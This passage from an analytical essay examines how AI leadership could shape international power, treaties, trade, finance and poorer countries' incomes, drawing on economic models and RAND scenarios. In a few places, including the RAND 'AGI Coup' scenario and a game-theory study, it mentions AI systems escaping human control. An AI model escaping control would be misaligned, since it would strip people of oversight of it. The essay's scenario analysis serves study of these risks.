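Negotiators would also have to choose what a treaty should count. Chips are the obvious choice because they are physical and come from few factories. But the efficiency of algorithms is tripling each year, so a country whose methods were about seven and a half months ahead could do as much with half the chips. Equal numbers of chips would not guarantee equally capable AI, although they would limit how many copies each side could run.

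Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a second processor on each AI chip to verify or restrict how its owner uses it. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, so that neither had to trust the other's design. Among other uses, they suggest guarantees about the balance of power. Inspectors would examine one finished chip in every thousand, which would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips and a more than 99% chance of catching a batch of 5,000, so large-scale cheating would be difficult. But a single altered device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and states would have to account for the millions of existing chips that lack the processor.

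Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, expect a general treaty to fail because civilian and military AI look so alike that inspectors would need access to each side's secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. This might make surprise less likely, but it would not stop one state's economy from outgrowing the others.

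Other proposals do not need a treaty on parity. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each invests enough to stay close to the other and protects itself against accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts surviving the transition ahead of winning a race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show that shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, could make cooperation worthwhile.

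An agreement that kept rivals near parity would prevent any of them from becoming preponderant, so a state that expected to win would have little reason to sign it. The present lead of several months may be small enough for rivals to reach an agreement. If the lead grew, the leader would have less to gain from an agreement, and the follower would have more reason to doubt that the leader would honor it.

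### Whether a bid for preponderance could defeat itself

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on an American promise to China. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on AI. China would have to believe that the United States would keep this promise for decades, even though it could safely break it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would accept American assurances of this kind. If China also distrusted them, it would have the most reason to act before the American lead became secure.

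An open race for a monopoly would therefore be the approach most likely to provoke resistance. Rivals would realise they had little time left, and the race could frighten the allies on whom the American chip industry depends. Even one ally withholding its supplies could do more lasting damage to the American lead than Chinese sabotage of a few data centres. In Sytsma's simulations, too, denying the leader supplies worked best where its growth depended on hardware.

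A gradual commercial lead would provoke less resistance, because other states would share in the gains and none would face a sudden threat to its survival. Such a lead is more likely to produce relative than absolute preponderance, since the trade that keeps other states content also spreads the technology. To gain absolute preponderance, the leader would have to keep its best AI from countries that together have most of the world's output, and they would then have both the motive and the means to combine against it. It could succeed only if it pulled ahead before they cooperated, and even then its nuclear-armed rivals could probably deter an invasion.

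## What a single AI leader would mean for trade, finance and poorer countries

If one country gained a lasting lead in AI, the others would have to trade with it, borrow from it and buy its technology largely on its terms. It might use that position to benefit everyone or only itself. But economic models suggest the poorest countries would fall further behind even if the leader shared its AI freely, because replacing workers with machines saves the most money where wages are high.

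### A generous leader or an extractive one

The stabiliser Kindleberger described kept its market open, lent against the business cycle and supplied cash in a crisis. A leader in AI could also share the technology itself. Published model weights are close to a public good, since one country can copy them without leaving fewer for others. But running a model takes chips, and a chip serving a user in Nairobi can't do other work at the same moment, so a generous leader would have to share compute as well as models. CNAS recommends that the United States offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy, and avoid needless limits on their choices.

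An extractive leader would charge each country as much as it could pay and demand political concessions for access. It could tailor its terms more precisely than an oil exporter can, because a company that hosts a model can see who is using it and set a different price and quality of service for each customer. An oil exporter has more trouble charging different prices because a country that buys oil cheaply can resell it to a neighbour.

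AI gives a leader reasons both to share access widely and to restrict it. A frontier model costs billions of dollars to develop but little to copy, so foreign customers help pay for it. This favours wide access as long as the leader has chips to spare. When chips are scarce, serving foreign customers leaves fewer for use at home. Wide access also helps others imitate the technology. An undisputed leader would have no equal competitor to hold its prices down.

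Recent American trade policy suggests that the United States would not be generous to other countries if it led in AI. Gopinath (2026) notes in *The Third Wave* that Washington justified its tariffs of April 2025 by pointing to global trade imbalances. The government gave the same reason for new tariffs after the Supreme Court struck those down. A government that already restricts imports would have even less reason to welcome them once robots at home could make the same goods.

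### What the leader would still need from others

In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) report on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) workshop where about 50 economists and AI experts considered two five-year scenarios. Both assumed that AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s, but it spread slowly in one and almost without friction in the other. The participants expected fast adoption to bring factories back to rich countries, because robots would cut labour costs there, and to reduce demand for migrants.

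Foreign markets would matter to the leader for longer than foreign labour would. About three quarters of world output comes from outside the United States, so American AI companies need customers abroad. If the United States ever produced half of world output, foreigners would be a smaller part of the market, and it could use much of what it made to build more robots at home.

The United States also invests more than it saves and borrows the difference from abroad. Very fast growth would make it want even more capital at first, though it could later pay for investment out of its own profits. It would still need other countries' minerals, and their chipmaking equipment until it learned to make its own. The leader would therefore probably need goodwill most early on, and countries that wanted guarantees of access would do best to ask for them then.

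### A model of the gap between rich and poor

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, modelled what would happen if better AI reached rich and poor countries at the same time. Their two regions have the same number of workers and differ only in overall productivity. This makes income per person 15 times as high in the rich region, which is the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. "Robots" in the model include software and any other machines that can replace workers. Each region's output is

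Y = A·K^α·[e^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − e)^(1/σ)·(bZ)^((σ−1)/σ)]^((1−α)σ/(σ−1))

Here A is overall productivity, K is ordinary capital, L is the number of workers, Z is the number of robots and b is how productive each robot is. The constants α and e set the weights of capital and human labour, and σ measures how easily robots replace people. Robots initially account for 4% of income in the rich region. The AI revolution then doubles b in both regions.

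Robots cost the same everywhere, but wages (w) do not, so firms in the rich region use far more of them:

(robots per worker, rich) / (robots per worker, poor) = (w rich / w poor)^σ

The table solves the model's equations for the long run. Alonso and colleagues report the same 39% gain for the rich region.

| σ | Robots per worker, rich region relative to poor | Gain in output, rich region | Gain in output, poor region | Income gap afterwards |
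|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 times | 5% | 5% | 15 times |
| 2 | 200 times | 15% | 1% | 17 times |
| 3 | 2,800 times | 39% | 0.15% | 21 times |

When σ is 3, the poor region has so few robots that doubling their productivity has little effect. The result depends heavily on σ. A comparison of wages and factory robots in 43 countries suggests a value of about 1.65, and studies of information technology have found values between 2.1 and 3.3. The divergence is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

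Savers in the poor region also invest in the rich region, where robots earn high returns, and when σ is 3 the poor region's output falls for a time. Banning such investment would prevent most of the fall, but the savers would lose the income from owning the rich region's robots. The ban would have little effect on the rich region, where interest rates would rise only slightly more without the poor region's savings. Poor countries could therefore gain little leverage by threatening to keep their money at home.

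In another version, robots replace only unskilled workers and the rich region gains 23% instead of 39%. When the model also includes two kinds of goods, the poor region specialises in the kind that uses more unskilled labour. Robots make those goods cheaper, and the poor region's output can fall permanently. The price effect would reverse if machines replaced skilled workers instead. Current AI is better at office work than at farm work. For now, it may lower the price of software and professional advice, which poor countries buy, relative to the crops they sell, but capable robots would weaken that advantage.

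The argument from low wages is also weaker for software than for machinery. An AI service that costs a few hundred dollars a year could be worth buying even where a worker earns $2,000. But the model assumes perfect competition, so it leaves out the monopoly profits that a single leader might collect.

### The cost of adopting AI ten years late

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates what poorer countries would lose if AI changed their economies later than those at the frontier. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder, and the essay's author makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries. The model treats the economy as a set of tasks, of which machines do a fraction f:

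Y = (K/f)^f · (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

Growth rises with automation. In the central scenario, frontier economies automate everything over 15 years, following an S-shaped curve, and then grow by 18% a year. Poorer economies follow the same curve ten years later.

The lag comes from the cost of machines relative to labour. If a country's ratio of machine costs to wages is c times as high as the leader's, and machine costs halve every h years, the lag is

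D = h · log₂(c)

If the cost of a robot halves every three years, one that costs ten times as much as a worker will take about ten years to match the worker's cost. In the essay's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. At that rate, the robot would take about 14 years to become cheaper than the Malawian worker.

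Past technologies give some support for a lag of this length. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. Using AI throughout an economy also requires reliable electricity, skilled managers and a lot of capital, so Coefficient Giving considers ten years a conservative guess.

The calculation covers 25 years and the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is now $4,200. By the end of that period, their incomes are about a fifth of what they would have been without the lag. The total loss is worth $1.2 quadrillion today, with future income discounted at 4% a year. Shortening the lag by one year is worth about $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's annual output. That is well below a tenth of the total loss, probably because growth compounds,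 so each further year removed is worth more than the last.

Most of this gap comes from the assumption of 18% growth. If a fully automated economy grew by 5% a year, and countries still waiting for AI grew by 2%, a ten-year delay would leave their incomes only about a quarter lower. The model also assumes that robots can do most physical work. Coefficient Giving accepts that its argument would matter much less if they couldn't, since poor countries could specialise in goods that people still made by hand.

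The model may be too optimistic in assuming that poorer countries eventually automate as fully as rich ones. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many have still not fully adopted electricity. The countries that did catch up usually began by exporting goods made with cheap labour and used the earnings to buy machines, a route that AI could close off.

The model doesn't include a leader that restricts access. If restrictions lengthened the lag by a year, they could cost poorer countries tens of trillions of dollars. Lifting them would not be enough to close the gap. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) recommends policies that both improve access to AI and reduce the cost of learning to use it in countries below a certain skill level. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), which uses another IMF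 model, finds that rich countries would probably gain more even if poor ones were better prepared and had better access to data and technology.

### Exports and taxes in poorer countries

Countries that export clothing and other labour-intensive goods would have the most to lose from automated factories elsewhere. The timing is especially bad for Africa, which Alonso and colleagues expected to supply more than half of the growth in the world's labour force by 2030. Coefficient Giving sees no reason why AI would make Ethiopia's garment industry more competitive. It expects demand to grow mainly for tourism, energy and the minerals used in machines.

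Suppliers to the AI industry are already gaining. Gopinath attributes a huge increase in Taiwan's trade to the AI boom, and thinks the boom explains why world trade has held up better than expected. Mineral exporters could benefit too, but a single leader that bought most of their output could hold down the price, whereas two rival buyers would have to bid against each other.

AI would also make it harder for governments to raise money. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that it could reduce revenue from taxes on labour while displaced workers need more support. The problem is worse for a country that imports its AI. Suppose an employee costs a firm $10,000 a year, of which the government collects $2,000. If the firm replaces the employee with a foreign AI service for $4,000, its profit rises by $6,000 and a 25% profit tax brings in $1,500, which leaves the government $500 worse off. If the supplier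 charged $8,000 instead, the profit tax would bring in only $500 and the government would lose $1,500.

The importing government could tax the AI service itself, but a leader without competitors might threaten to withdraw the service. The leader's own government could raise revenue more easily because the profits would arrive in its territory, though it would still have to tax them effectively.

### Profits, capital and the dollar

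If the United States led in AI, foreigners who own American shares would receive some of the profits. Gopinath puts foreign holdings of American shares at about $41 trillion, or 44% of the output of the world outside the United States, up from about 20% before the 2008 financial crisis. Only people and institutions with money to invest would benefit in this way.

An AI boom that raises American share prices makes the United States look more indebted in the national accounts, because foreigners own some of those shares. Foreigners own more in the United States than Americans own abroad, by an amount equal to 90% of American GDP. Past borrowing explains about 50 percentage points of this gap, and the rise in American share prices explains the rest.

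Foreign holdings of American shares would also spread a crash. If those shares lost a third of their value, foreign owners would lose the equivalent of about 15% of their countries' annual output. Gopinath estimates that a crash like the one after the dot-com boom would reduce American GDP by 2.5%, and suggests that an event like DeepSeek's breakthrough could set one off. A rival that caught up could therefore damage the leader's finances before taking any of its customers.

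In such a crisis, a generous leader would lend dollars to other countries. The dollar is on one side of about 90% of currency trades and makes up 57% of official reserves, according to IMA India's *Dollar at the Crossroads*, which reports a talk by Eichengreen. Agarwala (2026), in *The Monetary Order in the Age of AI*, suggests that AI could strengthen the dollar's position through a "compute-dollar". Countries that had to pay for AI services in dollars would need to earn and hold more of them, as oil importers have. The mechanism is plausible, but AI services are still a small part of world trade.

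The dollar may not need this help. Bordo and Bastidon (2026) tested a model of currency dominance against a broad set of possible shocks in *Currency Dominance Is Not Forever* and found that these affected the dollar only marginally, if at all. Prasad (2026) finds that the dollar's economic and institutional foundations have weakened but that it has no good replacement. Russia now uses China's currency for much more of its trade than it used to, but by Gopinath's figures, other countries politically distant from Washington use it for only about 2 to 2.5% of theirs.

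*The End of Dollar Dominance*, from SEACEN, a research centre for Asian central banks, argues that investors are becoming less willing to accept a lower return for the safety and convenience of dollar assets. An extractive AI leader could speed up this change by giving other countries more reason to avoid its currency. They would still need somewhere else to put their money, so any move away from the dollar would probably be slow.

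### Two blocs, many powers or joint control

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), compares a world with one dominant developer of AGI to a world with several. It describes eight scenarios, based on earlier research and 26 interviews. Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for the size of their effects and did not estimate how likely each one was.

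| Outcome | Several developers | One dominant developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Democracies share AGI and deny rivals the chips and data to match it | "The New '90s": Washington controls the best AGI and decides who may use it |
| Its adversaries gain | "Cold War 2": China reaches rough parity with the United States | "Authoritarian Advantage": China puts AGI to wide use and exports surveillance systems |
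| Both lose power | "The Wild Frontier": companies, criminals and small states all get AGI | "The AGI Coup": AI systems escape human control |
| Development is halted | "The Corked Bottle": a treaty follows an accident, but both powers cheat | "Mushroom Cloud Computing": China risks war to avoid falling permanently behind |

Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a crucial influence on the outcome, but it determines little by itself, since their centralised and decentralised scenarios both include good and bad results for the United States. They also judge results mainly by American power, so their scenarios are less useful for assessing which arrangement would be best for everyone else.

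Two rival blocs would give other countries a choice of supplier. Some countries also profit as intermediaries in trade between the rivals. China's direct share of American imports has fallen to about 8%, its level before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. But Gopinath notes that Vietnam now imports more from China and sells more to the United States. A complete split would end such trade and force more countries to choose a side.

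A wide spread of AI would probably keep prices lowest, because no supplier could charge much more than the cost of running a model. It would also make misuse hardest to prevent. In "The Wild Frontier", states struggle to deal with criminals and careless developers whose systems are as good as the states' own.

None of the eight scenarios involves full joint control of AGI. The treaty in "The Corked Bottle" comes closest, but it limits development without creating a shared system, and weak inspections leave each side suspecting the other. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls instead for a global security architecture that would keep relations between competitors reasonably stable. Keohane's argument that a small group can provide public goods applies here too, if the members can check on one another. Poorer countries would gain a say only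 if the group admitted them. Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that they have little say now.

### Whether one leader would be safer

A secure leader could take the time to test its systems properly, because no rival would be close to overtaking it. It could also keep dangerous models away from criminals and would have the resources to steady the world economy in a crisis. The case for a single leader is strongest if AI helps attackers more than defenders, as "The New '90s" assumes. Wide access would then be dangerous, and a single careful owner might be better than many owners who take less care.

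But the leader would have fewer reasons to be careful or fair. A government that could police its population and run its factories with machines would depend less on its citizens' cooperation, and its foreign customers might have no other supplier. Coefficient Giving cites a warning from its former co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky that whoever held power after such a transition might keep it indefinitely.

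A single leader could also be fragile. An election could replace a generous government with an extractive one, and an error in one country's AI systems could affect every country that relied on them. "The AGI Coup" starts with a few dominant companies racing one another, so concentration in one country does not by itself remove the pressure to cut corners.

Poorer countries might do better under a generous single leader than between two hostile blocs, but they would have no way to keep the leader generous. A second supplier, even one several months behind, would limit what the leader could demand. The New '90s scenario has no such safeguard, because other countries are more than a year behind in developing AGI and several years behind in putting it to use.
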